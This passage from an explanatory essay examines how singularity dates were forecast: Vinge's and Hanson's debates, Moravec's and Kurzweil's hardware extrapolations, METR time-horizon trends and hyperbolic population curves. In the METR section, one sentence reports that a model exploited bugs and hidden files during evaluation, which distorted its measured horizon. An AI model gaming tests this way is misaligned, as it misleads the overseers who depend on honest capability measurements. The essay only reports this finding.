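As evidence, he then cited records of the largest known prime number. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly, and finding a very large one takes a great deal of computing. The record had 79 digits in 1951, 378,632 in September 1996 and more than two million in June 1999. He writes that the number of digits follows a remarkably straight line on a semi-logarithmic graph, and its average doubling time is a little over three years. Using a method from Greg Jones, an aerospace engineer, he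 estimated a nearly 80 per cent chance that a prime of three million digits would be found by November 2001. On 14 November 2001, a volunteer's computer found one with more than four million digits.

This forecast specified a measured quantity, a date and a probability, and it came true. But it is weaker evidence for Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) than Broderick believed. The four records between 1996 and 1999 came from a project that uses spare time on thousands of volunteers' computers. Part of the rise therefore reflects an increase in the number of volunteers, which can't keep doubling forever. The records' growth did slow later. The October 2024 record has about 41 million digits, whereas the old doubling time would have given more than 400 million.

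Broderick also showed how much a change of unit can alter how fast progress seems. He writes that going from one million digits to two sounds dull, but is equivalent to doubling the number itself every eleven seconds for sixteen months. The arithmetic is right. The same progress is about one doubling in digits and about four million doublings in the size of the number, but only the digit count has much to do with how fast computers improved.

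His overall verdict was more cautious than the book's title suggests. He scored ideas on a joking scale of "bogosity", from zero for evolution to ten for flat-Earth theory, with cold fusion at about nine. He gave a five to the near-term prospects of nanotechnology and, "for the moment", to the curve of science rising towards superhuman minds.

### Can anyone date it at all?

Clemmensen came to think that everyone's forecasts, including his own, were illogical. He argued that if technology advances exponentially or faster, most of the change needed for the singularity will happen in the final year before it. Someone forecasting it ten years ahead has therefore seen almost none of the relevant progress and has no grounds for a date. Broderick found this persuasive and called the project of his own book "both quixotic and impossible" in that sense.

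The arithmetic only partly supports Clemmensen. If a quantity doubles every eighteen months, the last year contributes 37 per cent of the final level and the last ten years contribute 99 per cent. For most of the growth to come in the last year, the quantity has to double in less than a year. Even then, a steady exponential is no harder to extend when most of the growth lies ahead, because the last year continues the same straight line on a semi-logarithmic graph.

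His argument is much stronger if the growth rate itself keeps changing, as he expected. He thought exponential growth would become "hyper-exponential" once machines could produce breakthroughs in rapid succession. Nobody can measure in advance how fast that will happen, so past trends can't be used to date it. Broderick accepted the same picture of runaway progress. If Broderick found the objection persuasive for dates ten years ahead, he had even less reason to trust dates thirty or fifty years ahead.

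It was also unclear what a date would refer to. *Spike or Swell* (Broderick, 1998) reports a distinction from a mailing list between a "spike", an almost instantaneous transition, and a "swell", which is fast by historical standards but takes time. A spike can be dated to a single day. Vinge told his San Diego audience, with a smile, that some fans had formed a 2014 Club and settled on 13 May. Two forecasters could agree completely about the course of a swell and still date it twenty years apart, because no single day marks it.

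In his 1998 replies, Vinge called the suggestion of infinity probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He thought near-vertical progress was a plausible side effect of superhuman intelligence, but he didn't necessarily see vertical asymptotes, which are lines that a curve approaches as it heads to infinity. So a reader can't find Vinge's date the way Stine found his, by looking for the point where a graph turns vertical.

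### Social resistance

Russell Blackford, an Australian writer and critic, objected that societies might resist. A forecast that extends technical trends assumes that voters, legislators and courts will let them continue, but people may well fight over technologies that change human bodies and minds.

Vinge had already made the usual argument against bans in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a serious argument where rivals watch each other closely, but it is less convincing for life extension or the redesign of children, where a country that waits doesn't obviously lose a war or a market.

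Vinge's reply addresses only whether the transition comes, but Blackford's objection also affects when. A law that delayed research by twenty-five years would not change Vinge's conclusion, but it would move a forecast of 2030 to 2055. Vinge knew how far events could shift the date. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), he put a devastating plague war at the turn of the millennium, and the singularity arrives only after 2210. He explained that he needed civilisation to last long enough to support a plot.

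Max More, a philosopher and futurist, argued on economic grounds that even a sudden superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still expected an extremely fast transition, but he wrote that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it.

### Hanson's collection of criticisms

More was responding to an invitation from Hanson, who thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998, Hanson asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on a mailing list for two weeks that September.

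Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen, argued that people always pay most attention to quantities that are about to peak, because those are the hottest trends. Stine's choice of vehicle speed in 1961 fits this well. Vinge conceded the point but thought computing was a special case. Speed and energy were impressive in themselves, but powerful computation is plausibly connected to the creation of superhuman intelligence, which is an independent reason to watch that trend. His reply is a good defence of choosing computing, but it doesn't show that the trend will last, which Chislenko's remark also called into question.

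Vinge also suggested how the forecast might fail. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the singularity never came by citing a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in ability. A forecaster who relied on the hardware curve would greatly overestimate software's progress.

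He didn't claim that the rule was true, and admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if programmers went on specifying large systems exactly, but he thought the singularity was likely if they turned to less predictable, more biological methods and the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen years later were best described in animal terms. Neural networks, which programmers train on examples instead of writing out line by line, took over much of AI research from about 2012 and fit his description fairly well. His prediction is one of the more useful in the debate because it concerns the step from hardware to minds, which the trend lines leave out.

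The sharpest exchange was about a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer who wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible. The year before, in *Review of "The Spike"* (1997), he had called Broderick's book "Wrong, but interesting and informative", which he considered the best anyone could hope for in a book about the future. In his model, computers match people in about 2035 and take over the work of improving computers. They take two years to double their speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on until speed becomes infinite.

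Hanson answered that if more thinking shortened the doubling time, the growth of the world's population should have shortened it already, and it hadn't. He added that nobody would expect doubling the number of computer researchers next year to halve it. Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, and that this feedback had produced ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the model to illustrate feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. That reply makes the model harder to refute, but it also means the model's calculation can't be used as a prediction.

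Yudkowsky's confidence came from his belief that, with computing power equal to a brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman intelligence within five years. Each specialist was confident about his own field and trusted the others about theirs. Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for the hardware, and would reassure Drexler if he worried about the software.

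Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted Vinge's milder claim that a superhuman world would be "qualitatively less understandable" than ours, but treated timing as the central issue and wanted to know where the dates came from. Nine days later he gave up, writing that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman minds would come and how fast change would be afterwards, but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". He thought the same of Drexler on nanotechnology. This was a little unfair to Vinge, who had at least published the hardware argument, but nobody in the selected posts derived the 2030 date.

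Vinge thought a very rapid takeoff was most likely, though he called any bet "really foolish". He thought the second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

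## How a date is read from an exponential curve, and how far off it can be

For a forecast that extends an exponential trend, Hanson's question about the dates has a short answer, one line of algebra. The forecaster calculates a crossing date, the date at which the trend line reaches its threshold. If a quantity stands at *x*₀ today and grows at a rate *g*, it will be *x*₀e^(*gt*) after *t* years. Setting this equal to the threshold *L* and solving for *t* gives

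*t* = ln(*L*/*x*₀) / *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is often easier to count doublings. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings and a millionfold increase about twenty. At 18 months per doubling, the thousandfold gap in Vinge's San Diego talk therefore takes 15 years to close, and a millionfold gap takes 30.

Two forecasters whose estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand will thus name dates only 15 years apart. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate. If the doubling time is two years instead of 18 months, the shorter wait grows from 15 years to 20 and the longer one from 30 to 40. A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by the same number of years however far away it is, but an error in the rate moves it further the longer the wait.

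### Moravec's date

Moravec derived his threshold of 100 million MIPS by comparing the retina with robot vision programs. By 1998 a single AI program could use about 500 MIPS, so the gap was a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. Moravec mentions three doubling times. Counting from 1998, the two-year doubling of the decades after the war gives 2033, the 18-month doubling of the 1980s gives 2024, and the 12-month doubling of the late 1990s gives 2016. He wrote that the 2020s followed from "the present rate", which is later than the 12-month doubling gives. Price may explain the difference, because his forecast was for machines costing about $1,000 and researchers often used more expensive ones.

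Most of the wait is for the price to fall. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to have more than enough power within a decade. But he didn't think anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people are so cheap. Getting from $20 million to $1,000 takes 14 doublings, or 21 years at 18 months each. Those years depend on a judgement about what people will pay, and Moravec described an exception in chess, where IBM and others had donated large computers for the publicity.

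The threshold is also less certain than the calculation suggests. Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume, using a factor of 100,000. By his own figures, the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count gives a factor of only 1,000. The threshold would then be a hundred times lower, and the date ten years earlier at an 18-month doubling time.

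Moravec offered chess as the one check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it was doing the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the numbers match. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and an estimate ten times higher would fit equally well with an efficiency of one three-hundredth.

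In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier forecast from the 1980s, in which he scaled by neuron count, got 10 million MIPS, and predicted a $10,000 computer of that power by about 2020 or 2030. His 1998 forecast requires ten times the power at a tenth of the price. That hundredfold increase in power per dollar should have delayed the date by about ten years, but the date hardly moved because the trend had become steeper. Anyone who saw only the two dates might have thought the second confirmed the first.

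### Kurzweil's route to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, about a hundred times Moravec's figure if a calculation is roughly an instruction. In *The Singularity*, an Edge interview, he gave a figure twice as high, which takes only one more doubling to reach.

The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* fits a formula to the computers of the twentieth century and uses it to predict that $1,000 will buy the computing capacity of one human brain in about 2023, that one cent will buy the same capacity in about 2037, and that $1,000 will buy the capacity of the whole human race in about 2049. The book takes the capacity of the human race to be that of ten billion brains, or 10²⁶ calculations per second.

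Under this formula, computing per dollar grows faster than exponentially, though it never becomes infinite. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so the doubling time shrinks, from about 14 months in 2005 to less than nine in the 2040s. Kurzweil based this on the historical record. In *Merging of Mind and Machine*, published in Scientific American, he wrote that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year when he was writing.

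If the doubling time had stayed at its 2005 value, his date for when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing would slip only from 2023 to 2025. His date for when it buys as much computing as the whole human race would slip from 2049 to about 2063. Most of the later forecast's apparent precision therefore depends on the acceleration continuing for another forty years.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts Kurzweil's repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human being can. A timeline of his forecasts in the German computing magazine Computerwoche lists a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer in 2020, computers simulating the whole brain in 2025, and machines matching human intelligence in range and subtlety by 2030. The hardware curve gives only the 2020 date. The other nine or ten years are for working out how the brain does what it does, and the curve can't date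 that any more than it can date uploading.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out how Kurzweil arrives at 2045. He assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, though the appendix's formula gives 2049. At that price, one year's spending would buy 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times his figure for all living human intelligence.

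But by the same calculation, one year's new machines would equal the human race in the early 2030s. The arithmetic gives no reason to set the threshold at a billion human races rather than one. A reader who thinks one is enough to make the future unpredictable should date the singularity more than ten years earlier than Kurzweil does, from the same data.

### Why the dates cluster

Other estimates of the brain's computing speed are much further apart. A critique of Moravec on the science-education site Serendip Studio puts the brain at 10¹⁸ MIPS, assuming 10¹² neurons that each process a million instructions a second. The product is actually 10¹⁸ instructions per second, or 10¹² MIPS, which is ten thousand times Moravec's figure, not ten billion times. At an 18-month doubling time, even this millionfold error moves the crossing date by only 30 years.

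The table applies the formula to four estimates of the brain, starting each time from 500 MIPS in 1998.

| Instructions per second for a brain | Basis | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Moravec's retina, scaled by neurons | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec's retina, scaled by volume | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
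| 10¹⁸ | Serendip Studio, corrected | 2029 | 2044 | 2060 |

The estimates differ by a factor of a million, yet eight of the twelve dates fall between 2014 and 2034. Forecasters who all used the same fast trend could disagree about nearly everything to do with the brain and still arrive at dates within a couple of decades of each other. Someone who collected the dates without the calculations might well mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

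When a technology improves slowly, disagreement about the threshold spreads the predicted dates widely. At 5 per cent a year, a thousandfold disagreement puts them 138 years apart. Because computing improves faster than most other technologies, forecasts based on it will seem to agree more closely, even if the forecasters know no more than others do.

### Does enough hardware produce a mind?

All of these dates are for when machines reach a certain computing power, but a forecast of the singularity must also cover when they become intelligent. Moravec argued that intelligence would follow soon after the computing power. In robot vision, he wrote, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 1,000 MIPS for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Programs that read text and recognise speech had also improved as researchers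 got faster machines.

In 1998, Moravec responded to the objection that computers had improved enormously since 1960 but AI had not. He argued that AI researchers hadn't had the improved computers. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets shrank and more groups shared them, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. From then on, the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read, recognise speech and drive across the country.

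This explains the stagnation well, and it implies that progress should have continued as the hardware improved, which is testable. It supports the threshold less well. Moravec's examples from vision stop at 10,000 MIPS, where he admits that the data fade, and his threshold for the whole brain is ten thousand times higher. His examples also show that certain tasks became possible once there was enough computing power, but not that power was all they needed.

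Moravec's best record is of chess programs. The rating of the top programs rose from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, while the number of positions they could explore rose ten-millionfold. That is roughly 80 rating points for each doubling of positions explored, though Moravec adds that a handful of good ideas also helped. Exponential growth in computing therefore produced a steady rise in the rating, which looks like Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", under which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware.

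This may not be so discouraging, because the rating scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the programs improved exponentially, so the shape of the trend depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI. No scale of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Hardware does have such units, which is a large part of its appeal to forecasters, but the threshold they care about is one of capability.

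Kurzweil told Edge that software readiness was more controversial than hardware readiness. He expected engineers to devise "biologically inspired models" largely by understanding how the brain works. His forecast therefore depends on progress in neuroscience, which may not keep pace with progress in chips.

An essay from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation Drexler co-founded, considers what would happen if people discovered the "secret sauce" of AI only after the hardware had become cheap and plentiful. Capability could then rise suddenly, because the computers would already be there. In that case the crossing date for hardware would be too early as a prediction for AI, since the software would still be missing. The date could also be too late, if someone finds a way to do the brain's work with much less computing than the brain uses. Moravec partly allowed for this,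 because his figure already assumes very efficient programs.

### How far off past trends have been

Even if a forecaster has the right threshold, the trend may wander. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured by how much. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From past dates, they extended the trend of the previous few years and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

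In their simplest model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster uses *m* years of data to look *T* years ahead, the variance of the error is

σ²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The second comes from past shocks, which have tilted the forecaster's estimate of the slope, and a wrong slope does more harm the further it goes. With 30 years of data and a forecast 30 years ahead the two terms are equal, and the typical error is σ√60, or about 7.7σ.

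Dividing this error by the growth rate converts it into years. For a fast technology with σ = 0.3 and growth of 0.46 a year, which is a doubling every 18 months, the error is about 5 years. For a slow one with σ = 0.1 and growth of 0.05 a year, it is about 15 years, even though σ is a third as large. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than these amounts. A short record also increases the error. With only five years of data, the error for the fast technology nearly doubles, to more than nine years.

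Farmer and Lafond rejected this model because the squared errors in their data were about twice as large as it predicts. The errors were larger because shocks tend to persist, so one unusually good year is often followed by another. A version of the model that allows for this fits well. The table gives results from both versions for some of their technologies, again with 30 years of data and 30 years to go.

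| Technology | Growth a year | Yearly shock (σ) | Error, simple model | Error, persistent shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4 years | 5 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 7 years | 9 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 8 years | 10 years |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 12 years | 16 years |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 31 years | 42 years |

DNA sequencing improved fastest but still has a larger error than transistors. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly usually have larger shocks too, so speed helps less in predicting the date than one might expect. For aluminium, the typical error over thirty years is as large as the expected improvement. There is a fair chance that its cost won't fall at all and will never reach the threshold, so an error measured in years means little.

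These results support the forecasters of the 1990s more than one might expect. Trends in technology do persist, and a date read from thirty years of transistor data is accurate to within about a decade if the threshold is right. But the longest forecasts in the main tests were for 20 years, and in the longer forecasts costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted. Farmer and Lafond also chose their 53 technologies after seeing the whole record. For example, they left out nuclear power because its cost had risen, which a forecaster in the 1950s could not have known would happen.

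Extrapolating by a different method isn't much of a check on a forecast. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced, whereas the forecasts above relate it to time. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared the two methods and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

### METR's time horizons

Forecasters now apply the same formula to AI directly, usually with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The measure tracks what AI systems can do, so forecasters who use it don't need Moravec's step from hardware to minds.

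METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the tasks take people, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself is usually much quicker.

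The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up in 2024. The evidence for a speed-up was only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the later results. In January 2026, using more tasks and models, METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and 196 days over the whole record. It corrected a mistake in its analysis that March. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, now gives about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole record.

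Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon would have to double 3.8 more times to reach a month of full-time work, which is about 167 hours. That would take about 11 months, until January 2027, if it doubles every 89 days, or two years if it doubles every 196 days. Both rates come from the same data, so the date depends on how much of the past the forecaster thinks is still relevant.

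METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a month of work in two doublings, or a little over seven months. Astra came out in September, so this would happen in spring 2027. The rise from 12 hours to 40 in seven months falls between the fast and slow forecasts, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR added longer tasks between the measurements.

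METR needed the longer tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old ones, as it had warned in May 2026. Cheating also makes a model's horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs and hidden files more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, and that the model's horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those attempts.

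METR also cautions against reading the horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people it times are like new hires who know nothing about the project, so a professional who knows the work would often be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do a day of an ordinary job, and horizons in other fields can be far longer or shorter.

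The November update included work that takes more judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents succeed much less often on the tasks of OpenAI's own researchers than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon on this work is therefore two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's.

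If the two horizons grow equally fast, a gap of that size delays the date by little more than a year, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the horizons grow at different rates. He finds that the horizon at 80 per cent success on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

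The choice of an 80 per cent success rate affects the result. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two published task lengths gives a 50 per cent horizon that doubled about every five months between March and October, while the 80 per cent horizon rose by only about a third over the whole period. Two points are too few to make these figures reliable, especially the 80 per cent figure, which lies well outside the published range. But they suggest why Naam can see near-stagnation in work where OpenAI reports rapid progress. On METR's own tasks the two horizons have grown at similar rates, so the gap between them here may reflect a difference between tidy tasks and real ones. A forecast that requires AI to work reliably without supervision should use the higher success rate, which would give a much later date.

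The growth rate may also be changing. METR reported on 5 November that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The 3.6-month doubling time presumably already includes some of the speed-up, so halving that figure would count that part twice. But if AI models help more as they improve, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and a formula with a constant growth rate will give dates that are too late.

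## Curves that reach infinity on a date

Forecasters usually replace the exponential with a hyperbolic curve when growth keeps speeding up because it feeds on itself. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a specific date, so they don't need to choose a threshold.

### Where the infinity comes from

Suppose that the percentage growth rate of a population is proportional to its size, *N*, so that a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. Then

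d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*

where *C* is a constant. The easiest way to solve this is to look at the reciprocal, 1/*N*, which falls by the same amount, 1/*C*, every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year has to reach zero. If *D* is the date when it does,

1/*N* = (*D* − *t*)/*C*, and so *N* = *C*/(*D* − *t*)

When 1/*N* reaches zero, *N* is infinite. Starting 60 years before that date, the population doubles in 30 years, then in 15, then in seven and a half, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 60 years. Yudkowsky's model of self-improving computers follows the same kind of curve.

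Johansen and Sornette show that the formula still reaches infinity at a finite date if the growth rate rises less steeply than this, as long as it rises with some positive power of *N*, however small. Anyone who assumes that growth will always feed on itself in this way has therefore already assumed that such a date exists, and the data only help them estimate when it comes.

### Doomsday on a Friday

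*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted this type of curve to the world's population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, which produces an S-curve, and this works well for fruit flies in milk bottles. *Doomsday* argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until the whole population plays a single game against nature, so a larger population might grow faster.

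They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The typical error was about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. The decimal .87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years, too wide to predict a particular day, and Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

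That date has now passed. The table compares the formula at the middle of each year with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 270% |

For more than thirty years after the paper came out, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted, by about 12 per cent in 1970. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms puts the population above the prediction even in 1994, halfway to doomsday, though the UN's current figures show the two about level by then. When Willms added data up to 2010, the data no longer supported the model.

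The growth rates had diverged much earlier. Actual growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's rate kept rising and overtook it in the mid-1970s. The actual population had built up a lead by then, so it took another twenty years to fall below the formula's. A forecaster who compared only the totals would have kept thinking the formula worked well for two decades after its mechanism had failed.

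Even if families had stayed large, the formula would have failed soon. Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (Equitable Growth, 2014) puts the growth of a preindustrial population with plenty of food at about 2.5 per cent a year. The formula's predicted growth passed that rate in 1987. Lower death rates allow somewhat faster growth, but no human population could grow by 16 per cent a year through births.

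Von Foerster and colleagues knew that the number of people couldn't become infinite. They wanted to intensify a dispute about population control, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". For fun, they also extended the formula backwards, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would reduce the average family to just over two children. The world average has since fallen from about five to a little over two, mostly without the taxes on large families that they mentioned.

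### Yakovenko's later date

Sixty-five years later, Yakovenko, a physicist, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* against ordinary time. On this graph a hyperbola becomes a straight line sloping down towards zero, and *N* becomes infinite on the date where the line meets the axis. Between about 1800 and 2000 the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they curve above it.

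Yakovenko finds that this hyperbola describes population only from about 1700, when he thinks the use of fossil fuels began to speed up growth. Before then, population followed a slower curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. This undermines the 1960 paper's claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years and Charlemagne to within 300. If Yakovenko is right, a forecast made in Elizabeth's reign would have put doomsday about 1,100 years too late.

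To describe what happens instead of the infinity, he changes the formula to

*N* = *C* / √((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

The 32 makes almost no difference long before 2030, but close to that year it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the population peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion and then declines. He attributes this to the time population takes to grow substantially, which had shrunk from thousands of years to about a human lifetime and couldn't shrink much further.

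That is a sensible reason to expect the hyperbola to break down around now, but it doesn't favor this formula over others that also avoid infinity. The curve is symmetrical, so it predicts that the population will fall back to its 1998 level by 2062, and there are no data yet to test the declining half. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s. Its estimates already put the population above Yakovenko's maximum, although he fitted his curve to the World Bank's slightly lower figures. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a formula in which population levels off without declining. He expected growth to be fastest around 2007, and later revised this to 2000, after growth had already peaked.

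### One date for people, output and shares

Each of these forecasts concerns a single curve. Johansen and Sornette made a much larger claim when they reported a common date of 2052 for population, output and share prices. Theirs is the most formal published version of date convergence. The study used six stock indices, including the Dow Jones back to 1790 and the S&P back to 1871. The paper describes its method and intermediate results in enough detail to show where the common date came from.

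They first tried to fit a hyperbola with the date left free, and found the problem "highly degenerate", meaning that many dates fitted the data about equally well, with errors that differed by no more than a few per cent. So they chose the dates themselves (2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for output and the indices) and plotted each series as if each date were right. All the plots looked acceptable. They then wrote that "approximately the same critical time" had emerged for every series. But they had put nearly the same dates into every series, so this agreement can't count as a result.

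The plots make the problem hard to see. Johansen and Sornette put the logarithm of the time remaining before the critical date on the horizontal axis, so they had to choose the date before plotting any points. A hyperbola then appears as a straight line. Stine's reversed logarithmic scale of 1961 had the same defect.

If a perfect hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030 but is plotted as if the date were 2050, its average slope on this kind of graph from the year 0 to 1900 is 1.05 instead of the correct 1. Ancient population estimates are too imprecise to reveal that difference. The slope rises noticeably only in the twentieth century, to 1.33. The first nineteen centuries of data therefore hardly help to choose between 2030 and 2050, even though they make up most of the record.

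A change in the fitted slope can also mask an error in the assumed date. For the S&P index, the fitted exponent is −1.10 if the date is 2040, −1.25 if it is 2050 and −1.40 if it is 2060. Yakovenko calls it "problematic" to identify the date from such plots, and he avoids the difficulty by graphing 1/*N* against ordinary time. Von Foerster and colleagues also plotted population against the time left until doomsday, but they had already estimated the date by a separate calculation, so their graph only illustrated it.

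### Where 2052 came from

Johansen and Sornette next added a constant to the formula and let the date vary, which produced their later dates, between 2067 and 2078. Of the indices, only the Dow and the S&P gave reliable results with a free date, and the paper reports no such fit for world output.

A third formula, which adds waves to the hyperbola, moved the estimate from the 2070s to 2052. The waves get shorter as the critical date approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Physicists have seen such "log-periodic" waves in materials that are about to break, and Johansen and Sornette had used them to study stock market crashes. Adding the waves cut the typical error for population to about a quarter of its previous size. The best solution for population gave a date of 2056, and a second gave 2079.

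The smaller error is weaker evidence than it seems, because the population series had 18 points and the formula with waves has seven adjustable numbers, three more than before. Johansen and Sornette also note that demographers use statistical models to produce the figures for past centuries, so some of the waves may reflect the demographers' methods.

To check how reliable the date was, they added or removed a few points and refitted the curve. Removing the earliest points hardly changed the result. The table shows the results of changing the last year of the data instead.

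| Data end in | Fitted date of infinity | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

They left out the 1970 result, calling it a "significant discrepancy". The other seven fits gave dates from 2043 to 2062, which produced the estimate of 2052 ± 10. The margin is therefore how much the date varied between nearly identical sets of data, not an ordinary statistical margin of error.

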